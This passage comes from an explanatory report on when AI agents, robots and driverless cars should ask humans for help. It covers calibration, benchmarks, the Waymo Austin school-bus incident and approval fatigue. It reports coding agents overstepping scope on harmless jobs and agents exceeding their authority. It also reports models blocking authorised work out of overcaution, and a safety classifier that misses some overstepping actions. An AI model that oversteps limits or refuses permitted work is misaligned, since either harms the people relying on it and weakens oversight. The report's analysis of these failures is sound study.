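| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that the fitted line never gets down to half. Even when the figure made the prediction look almost certain, the model would still tend to escalate. (A straight line is a crude summary, because several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.)

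The prompts in this condition didn't mention costs, so the other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves. But a company that swaps one model for another may change how often its agents ask without realising it. Model size doesn't reliably predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

How often models escalate also depends on the type of question. When six of the models had to predict whom a person would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash, they escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference for most of them.

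### How accurate the models take themselves to be

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated cases. For example, if a model escalated 30 per cent of cases without the figure and had also escalated 30 per cent when the figure was 85 per cent, they took its estimate to be 85 per cent. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Their average estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent.

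A model can be well calibrated on average and still misjudge its accuracy badly on particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 per cent on average and was right 78 per cent of the time. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. Correcting for its average bias of 2 points would barely change either error.

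A model can overrate its predictions and still escalate most of them. Mixtral 8x7B did so, with the highest self-rating and one of the two highest thresholds. A company therefore has to measure both self-rating and threshold. The self-ratings are less secure because they assume that a model chooses the same way with or without an accuracy figure, but a model might escalate partly because it has no figure.

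### Stating the costs and reasoning about them

In a further test, the researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which sets the correct threshold at 75 per cent. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. This table gives the share of decisions that matched the correct threshold:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62% | 65% |
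| With the costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| With more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| With both | 79% | 87% |

Qwen improved little when it was only told the costs or only given room to reason; it needed both. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, although the problem takes only one multiplication. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

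Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B (trained it further on examples) to write out the calculation. It learned to copy the accuracy from the prompt, subtract it from 100 to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. It then chose correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time, across cost ratios from 2 to 50 and three ways of describing the costs. It also got every film case right, though it had not been trained on any.

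### The number in the prompt

These near-perfect scores measure how well the model uses an accuracy figure it is given. When the researchers removed the figure, the fine-tuned model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84 per cent.

Even the 84 per cent figure overstates how well the model judges when to ask. A model that always estimates its accuracy at 80 per cent will act when a mistake is twice as bad as a question and ask when a mistake is 50 times as bad, and both choices will usually be right whatever its real accuracy. The estimate matters most when the decision is close. When mistakes were four times as bad as questions, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

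A hotel with records of 119,390 bookings can calculate a figure from past guests similar to the next one. The robot at pipe A would need records of many similar pipes with similar briefings, including how many of those pipes turned out to be live, and few sites have such records.

The accuracy figure in the prompt can also be wrong. Suppose the prompt gives 95 per cent, based on an old record, when the true figure is 60 per cent. With a cost ratio of four, the fine-tuned model would put the expected loss from acting at 0.2 units and go ahead. The real expected loss is 1.6 units, so it should have asked, at a loss of one unit. The experiment would have marked the choice to act as correct, because it scored decisions against the figure in the prompt. Nothing in the training examples taught the model that this figure could be wrong.

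### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Agents may do better at noticing that a request is incomplete, since the evidence is in the request. Matsnev had agents give two ratings at each step. Before choosing an action, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (only one reading) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference they didn't state) to 1 (critical details missing). It had to ask if this rating was 0.5 or higher. It also rated its confidence in the action it chose, but that rating alone never triggered a question.

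He tested this with five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, and made about half the requests incomplete. A shopping request might leave out the colour, and a chore might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it got the full version. For comparison, he ran agents that gave only one confidence rating, either with or without a record of their earlier ratings.

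The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it caught. In the household, the two-rating agents averaged 0.68, compared with 0.39 for single-rating agents without a record and 0.50 for those with one, which are the gains of 73 and 36 per cent that Matsnev reports. In the shop, the averages were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21 respectively.

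Those gains look less impressive beside an agent that asks about every request, which scores 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete. The two-rating agents barely beat that score on household chores and fell well short of it on shopping requests. On average, they chose correctly whether to ask for 68 per cent of chores, up from 58 per cent with the simplest method, and for 49 per cent of shopping requests, up from 32 per cent. Always asking would be correct about 50 per cent of the time. Separating the two kinds of doubt therefore seems to help, but accuracy was low to begin with.

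The models also made different errors. On household tasks, 94 per cent of GPT-5.1's questions were justified, but it failed to ask about half the incomplete requests. DeepSeek's model asked about 93 per cent of the incomplete requests because it asked often, including about many complete ones. It finished only 23 per cent of its chores, compared with 54 per cent under the simplest method.

GPT-5.1's 94 per cent would fall in ordinary work if incomplete requests were rarer there. If one request in 100 were incomplete and the model otherwise behaved the same way, only about one in seven of its questions would be justified. A supervisor who got six needless questions for every useful one might well stop reading them carefully.

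The extra ratings reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. Across all five models and five sets of tasks, agents completed 28.6 per cent of tasks with the simplest method and 27.0 per cent with two ratings. On one set of website tasks, the rate fell from 32 to 19 per cent. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action. He thinks training would work better than prompting, and cites a small model whose accuracy at clarifying requests rose from 36.5 to 65.2 per cent after training.

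### What a confidence rating can be used for

The two-rating method did not eliminate overconfidence about actions. GPT-5.1's average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the method and the tasks. The request ratings were not much like probabilities either. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete chores that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48 to 4 per cent.

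Confidence ratings may still help to rank an agent's work so that a person checks the least certain results first. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that ranking only needs the results to be in the right order, whereas a rule for stopping needs a threshold that stays reliable.

A confidence score can rank runs well and still be misleading. Matsnev combined the confidence ratings from each household run into one score, which separated successes from failures very well. When he replaced the ratings with random numbers, the score did about as well. Failed runs tend to be longer, and his way of combining the numbers gave longer runs lower scores, so the score mostly reflected how long the run was.

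Xia and colleagues also identify doubt about whether the safeguards and working conditions are good enough to continue, which neither of Matsnev's ratings covers. An agent in Anthropic's security tests could have had a complete request and a promising next step and still needed to ask whether the network was really sealed.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces another approach, a system called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo doesn't rely on the model's confidence being accurate. In the paper's example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot should ask which one.

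KnowNo turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. The language model suggests four possible actions, the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a confidence score. The software then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which options are plausible enough to keep in the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the job.

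The cut-off comes from a calibration set, which in their experiments was 400 scenarios with the right answer marked. Suppose the target is to be right in 85 per cent of new scenarios. The software looks at the confidence that the model gave to each right answer and chooses a cut-off that 341 of the 400 reach. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the others, its right answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401. It therefore has a chance of at least 341 in 401, or 85 per cent, of reaching the cut-off and being in the set. (Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter, so that they could be 99 per cent sure the guarantee held for the particular 400 scenarios they had drawn.)

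Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both scores are above the cut-off, so both bowls stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. A robot that always chose the highest-scoring option would have correctly picked the plastic bowl here, but it would have picked the wrong bowl if the metal one had scored higher.

A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often but doesn't break the guarantee. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. The robot still reached the target but needed help in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 67 per cent with their main model.

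In one test, a robot arm that could ask for help sorted toy food to suit a person's tastes. It succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, against a target of 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without help. But it asked often, at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72 per cent of steps.

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not whether it completes the task. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot chose correctly 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers faithfully. Both assumptions fail in the two-pipe example, where the text describes a live pipe as empty and the supervisor reads from the same record.

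The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so errors can be concentrated in one kind of case. If 1 per cent of briefings are false and the target allows 5 per cent of choices to be wrong, a robot could act on every false briefing and still meet the target.

### When the site differs from the calibration data

The ranking argument for the 401 scenarios only works if the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may move to another where people use different names for things, and its model may assign lower confidence to the right answers. If only 70 per cent of the right answers now reach the cut-off, the robot's success rate can fall to 70 per cent, even though the software's stated guarantee is still 85 per cent.

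One remedy is to assume a limit on how different the new site is. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes an example in which the estimated difference was 0.129, so the probability of any event could differ by up to 12.9 percentage points between the two settings. To guarantee 80 per cent at the new site, an engineer would calibrate for about 93 per cent at the old one. Guaranteeing 95 per cent would require calibrating for 108 per cent, which is impossible, so the robot would have to ask every time. The remedy also requires somebody to know the limit, and nobody knows it for a site with an unknown fault.

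Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, proposes measuring a feature of the new conditions, such as traffic density, and generating artificial calibration data to match. The method adds a safety margin because the artificial data won't be perfect. It suits changes that somebody can name and measure, but it would not help with swapped labels on two pipes, because the swap would not affect any measurement the robot was taking.

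Other methods give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, or adjust the cut-off as results come in. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews both and develops the weighting method for agents whose own actions change the data they see. Adjusting the cut-off requires feedback on past decisions. This feedback is easy to get when a delivery robot goes to the wrong desk, but a cutting robot gets feedback about a live pipe only after it has cut the pipe.

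The model can change even when the site stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, changing how precisely the software stored each model's numbers and how much randomness it used in choosing words. Changing such settings, which engineers often do to save money, could upset the calibration on its own, so checks made only under the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be.

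Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) report more encouraging results in *CoFineLLM*. They trained a small model to produce smaller prediction sets, which cut the share of steps needing help in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes from 12.7 per cent with ordinary training to 9.7 per cent. They then gave the model 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating it. It needed help at 6 per cent of steps and got 98 per cent of missions right, above its 95 per cent target. However, the theory didn't guarantee this result, and the new missions used the same four types of task with different objects.

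### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the main evidence on how often agents ask in ordinary work, which laboratory tests can't show. It analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

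People interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns when they were new to the product and about 9 per cent once they had experience. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving each step, in over 40 per cent of sessions compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and interrupting it.

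| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
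| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common reason for interrupting is probably the most important here, because in some of those cases the agent lacked a fact that the person had and was carrying on without asking. Requests for approval made up only about a ninth of the agent's own stops, though that isn't necessarily too few. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. A rule requiring approval for every irreversible step would therefore affect few actions, which supports keeping a short list of mandatory stops.

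Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study counted Claude's questions without checking whether they were needed, and it couldn't count the ones Claude should have asked but didn't. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and the sessions came from one product used mostly by programmers. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its agent asks at the right times. It cites outside research, including a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by people. The survey is broadly consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't test its figures.

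### Tests of permission

Most of the experiments above test whether an agent knows the right answer or understands the request. An agent can do both and still lack permission to act. In 2026, researchers published several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on this problem.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often programming agents do more than they should on harmless jobs, such as tidying up files. Its designers found that if the prompt lists what the agent may touch, the agent only has to match its actions against the list, so the test no longer shows whether it can work out the limits for itself. According to a summary in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated the limits, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when the researchers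 removed them.

According to the summary, this is a sign that the agent was matching text instead of understanding the task. That may be right, but the result is encouraging for anyone writing a briefing, because one sentence about the limits prevented the problem. An agent may also depend heavily on that sentence, which is worrying if the sentence is wrong or is left out when the briefing is summarized.

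*DelegationBench* (2026) covers actions that are harmless and possible but perhaps unauthorised. Models asked for permission less often while working than their own judgements about the same kind of action would suggest, so asking a model in advance what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. The paper also reports that agents that asked more tended to overstep less in AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority.

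Agents can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* cites AgentBoundary, in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, models judging proposed actions held up permitted work far more often than they let unsafe work through. These findings are hard to reconcile with the evidence that agents overstep on harmless jobs. One possible explanation is that models react more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether it is authorised. At Deer Park the wrong flange looked just like the right one, so a model that relied on appearances would have had no more reason to stop than the crew did.

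In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and Harley (2026) test whether agents stay within their limits when doing so means failing the task. Each of the 30 security exercises has a goal that an agent can reach only by going outside the stated scope. They run each exercise with and without a written scope. The version without one is a useful control, because an agent that stays inside the limits only for lack of skill will fail both. The design resembles the situation in which Anthropic's models went looking for other targets, except that here the agent has a written scope.

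### False briefings

These tests mostly vary whether the agent has permission and whether the request is complete. They provide less evidence about how an agent handles a briefing that is complete and clear but false. A careful reader can notice that a detail is missing in Matsnev's tasks, but a false statement leaves no visible gap. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of how models use uncertainty, that most methods in research on tools help an agent decide whether to use a tool, but not what to do if the tool's answer is wrong.

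Anthropic's replays of its own incidents involve a false briefing, but they cover only a handful of situations that had already gone wrong. A proper test would need many ordinary jobs, some with true briefings and some with false ones, so that an agent couldn't get a perfect score by doubting every briefing.

Some of the false briefings should leave a clue the agent can find, like the open valve plate at Deer Park, and others should leave none. It would be unfair to mark an agent down for missing a fault that nothing revealed, but these cases would show how often only a mandatory stop would help. The test should also include permits that are valid, but for a different place or object, as at Bookham.

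How the simulated human answers matters just as much. In Matsnev's experiments, the simulated human always gives the correct details when asked about an incomplete request, and KnowNo assumes that the person answers faithfully. If the simulated supervisor sometimes answered from the same false record used for the briefing, the test could show whether an agent accepts the reply or asks for a fresh measurement.

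## What the human sees, answers and takes over

When an agent escalates, it passes information to its supervisor, just as the supervisor does to the agent in a briefing. The agent chooses what to send, and the supervisor usually sees nothing else. The supervisor may answer with a single word, which the agent may treat as final because a person gave it. Suppose the robot at pipe A sends its supervisor a close-up of the label and asks, "Does this say A?" The supervisor truthfully answers yes, without seeing the scratches around the screws just outside the picture.

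In January 2026, a driverless car in Austin, Texas, sent a person a reasonable question, received a wrong answer and drove past a school bus while children were boarding.

### The Austin school bus

The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. Other companies have similar arrangements. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

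The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It reports that the bus stopped at about 7.55 am on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped.

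The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

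The order of events is fairly certain because cameras on the bus recorded the traffic. The answer was clearly wrong. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the most useful details are still missing.

The human assistant may have seen live video or a still picture, from one camera or several, for ten seconds or for one. The remedy depends on what the assistant saw. If a still picture caught the lights between flashes, Waymo should send video, but if the assistant had a clear view and answered too fast, a better picture would not help. The assistant may also have misunderstood the question, which asked about two things at once. "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see any signals.

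It is also unknown how the car's software weighted the answer against its sensor data. The car had already stopped, presumably because its software had detected some reason to. In its reply to Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote assistance, Waymo says that its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. The "No" probably set the car moving, but the car might have been about to go anyway.

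NTSB reports only the order of events, but two other accounts give plausible causes. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that the car relied on the assistant's incorrect information.

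Markey's staff also ask whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. A picture that froze before the bus's arms came out could explain the assistant's answer, but an ordinary delay can't. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped.

### The earlier fault and the later incidents

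Waymo had already fixed a different problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a fault in software that the company released in August 2025. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident in January. The correction stops a car from making way for a bus when it should stay stopped. It would not necessarily help if a person had just told the car that the bus's signals were off.

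The violations continued. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that it has added one from 25 March. On 9 November the regulator began a review of 2,895 vehicles to see whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator is examining happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. It is not publicly known how many of these incidents involved a wrong answer from a person.

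Waymo replied briefly to the preliminary account, saying it appreciated NTSB's work. In November it said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. In January its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, had told CBS News that its cars safely met thousands of school buses a week and did better around them than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, so the cause may not be known before 2027.

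### Advice that a car can check

All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office points out that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim, but the incident doesn't show that the claim is false for every kind of advice. Waymo gives the example of an assistant who suggested a path round an obstacle. The car waited because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. This clear evidence of danger allowed it to reject the suggestion, at least for the moment.

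A factual answer is harder for the car to reject than a suggested path. The car asks about signals because its own reading of them is uncertain, or at least needs checking, so it may have little evidence against a confident "No". The companies' assurance is therefore weaker for answers about what a light or hand signal means.

Waymo insists that its remote assistants give advice and do not drive. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that they are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't steer remotely. His description fits the Austin case, where the assistant never touched a control but probably decided whether the car moved.

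The assistants work under some pressure. Waymo has about 70 on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. An assistant doesn't follow a car before it asks for help and returns to a shared pool afterwards, so they answer each question without having seen what led up to it. On average, they answer within seconds. Waymo judges assistants on correctness and handling time, and anyone who makes a mistake has to retrain before taking live requests again. Assistants therefore have a reason to double-check an answer, but also a reason not to, because checking adds to their handling time. There is no evidence that this affected the answer in Austin.

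No autonomous vehicle company would tell Senator Markey's office how often its remote assistants intervene. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the share of the assistants' answers that are wrong, which is needed to set an escalation threshold for a fallible supervisor. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has asked the regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

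### Three ways to put the question

The companies' letters describe several kinds of exchange between assistants and vehicles. Assistants at Zoox, another robotaxi company, can see the vehicle's view of its surroundings and its planned actions. At May Mobility, they suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, but this does not protect it against a wrong answer.

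The Austin question could have taken any of these forms:

| Form | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | Quick to answer | "No" has several meanings, and the assistant can't see what depends on it |
| Evidence with an estimate | "I detect a stop arm with 90% confidence. I plan to drive past. Is the arm out?" | The assistant can object to the plan or the evidence | It takes longer, and the estimate may sway the answer |
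| Cautious default | "I will wait until the arm folds. Is there a reason to go?" | One wrong "No" does not set the car moving | A car may wait for no reason |

A calculation shows how much one "No" should count. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the car thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the signals are on, and that assistants give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time whichever is true. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

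0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = about 16 per cent.

If driving past active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting, the car should keep waiting. On these figures, a "No" justifies driving on only if the car's estimate of the probability that the signals were active was below about one in three before it asked.

If a second assistant also said "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent, and the car could go. The second answer should come from someone watching live video, preferably from another camera, so that it counts as separate evidence.

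The cautious default of waiting suits a school bus particularly well, because the car has already stopped safely and can soon observe the answer. When the children are on board, the driver folds in the bus's stop arms and the bus leaves.

This default will sometimes make cars block the road for nothing, for example behind a bus that has broken down with its arms out. Waymo had a reason for teaching its cars not to obstruct buses. A time limit would solve most of this problem. After two minutes, say, the car could ask a more experienced assistant, who would have time to look carefully. The default would be harder to defend for a car stopped in a motorway lane.

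### Showing the agent's confidence

Experiments with ordinary computer users suggest that small changes in wording affect how people use a machine's answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because fewer of them accepted its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

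Showing people a model's confidence can help them decide when to trust it without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. Those who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions were no better. The researchers suggest that to correct the model's mistakes, a person also has to know something the model doesn't. By this reasoning, a confidence figure would have helped the assistant in Michigan only if they could make out the bus better than the car could.

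The figure may also sway someone who would otherwise have judged independently. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion, such as having them decide for themselves first. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with the usual display of a suggestion and an explanation. But they liked these designs least, which may explain why products seldom use them.

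A remote assistance tool could combine the two approaches. The assistant would first watch the video and answer without knowing the car's estimate. If the answer differed from the estimate, the screen would show the evidence: "The car detects an extended stop arm here. Please look again." Only these cases would take extra time. This is a guess based on experiments in which volunteers had no traffic waiting for them, so companies would have to test it on their own assistants.

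### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask people for permission far more often than for facts. A programmer may get dozens of requests in an afternoon to run a command or change a file, and nearly all of them are harmless. People then stop paying close attention and click "yes" with little thought, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests.

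A 93 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, because a careful user would approve the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were reasonable. Suppose that five requests in 1,000 are dangerous and a user refuses 70. The approval rate would be the same whether those 70 included all five or none. A company could measure attention better by occasionally inserting a fake request that any careful reader would refuse, much as airports insert images of weapons on baggage scanner screens.

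Research on visual search suggests that people reviewing an agent's commands may miss dangerous requests because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing commands is a different task, but dangerous requests are probably rarer than one in 100.

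The best way to replace most approvals is to limit what the agent can access. An agent in a sandbox with access to one folder and a few approved websites needs no permission to edit a file in that folder. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. Sandboxing works only if the sandbox is sealed as intended, which was the problem in the company's security tests.

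A second model can check the actions that remain. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks them without reading the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those to persuade it. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped. That miss rate is too high for irreversible actions. The classifier may still do better than a tired person, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same actions.

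People can then save their attention for the few points where the agent must stop and ask. Each request should describe the effect of the action, such as "Permanently delete 212 emails, including 40 from this week", not just the command.

### Taking the controls

Taking over is more demanding than answering. A driver who has been reading must find out where the car is in its lane, what is around it, how fast everything is moving, and why the system is handing back control. The driver can put their hands on the wheel long before they know any of this.

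Most studies time the driver's hand and foot movements. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to about 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if they had already practised a takeover, the warning included sound or vibration, or the situation was urgent.

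The average takeover time can be misleading because people react faster when they have to. A short takeover time therefore doesn't show that a short warning is enough. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to take control when there was no emergency.

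Understanding the scene takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. They placed the cars better after longer clips, with improvement levelling off at 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds may therefore know there is a car to the left but not that it is catching up.

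Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to settle their steering after the automation switched off.

Newer work supports the concern about distraction but is less clear about the value of a longer warning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) combined 48 articles and found that drivers took over less well after doing something else, especially if it used the same senses or movements as driving. It found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made them worse, and the displays researchers had tested to help drivers made no difference. Much of this research used simulators, and people who know they are in an experiment are probably readier to take over than drivers who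 are bored after an hour on the road.

### How much time the rules allow

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, the system must keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

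Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and within the range at which people's accuracy in placing the other cars had roughly levelled off in the study by Lu and colleagues. It is too short for the slowest drivers, and for the steering to settle. The regulation deals with the slowest drivers by requiring the car to stop itself. If a driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, though looking at the road does not show that the driver has understood what is happening on it.

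A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so a takeover is slower and rarer. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. Low speed gives a remote operator time to look around and reduces the risk if the video is delayed.

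Sometimes a person has to take over at the car itself, and may understand the situation there without knowing how to work the car. This happened to a police officer who needed to move a Waymo during the response to a shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage.

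People who take over from a software agent, by contrast, know how to work the computer but not what the agent has done to it. They also have to stop the agent first, which Summer Yue's messages failed to do. A programmer who interrupts an agent halfway through moving a database needs to know which records it has moved, which commands are still running and what would happen if they did nothing for ten minutes. The software should pause the agent completely before reporting what it has done, and should take the list of changes from the system's log in case the agent's summary has left something out.
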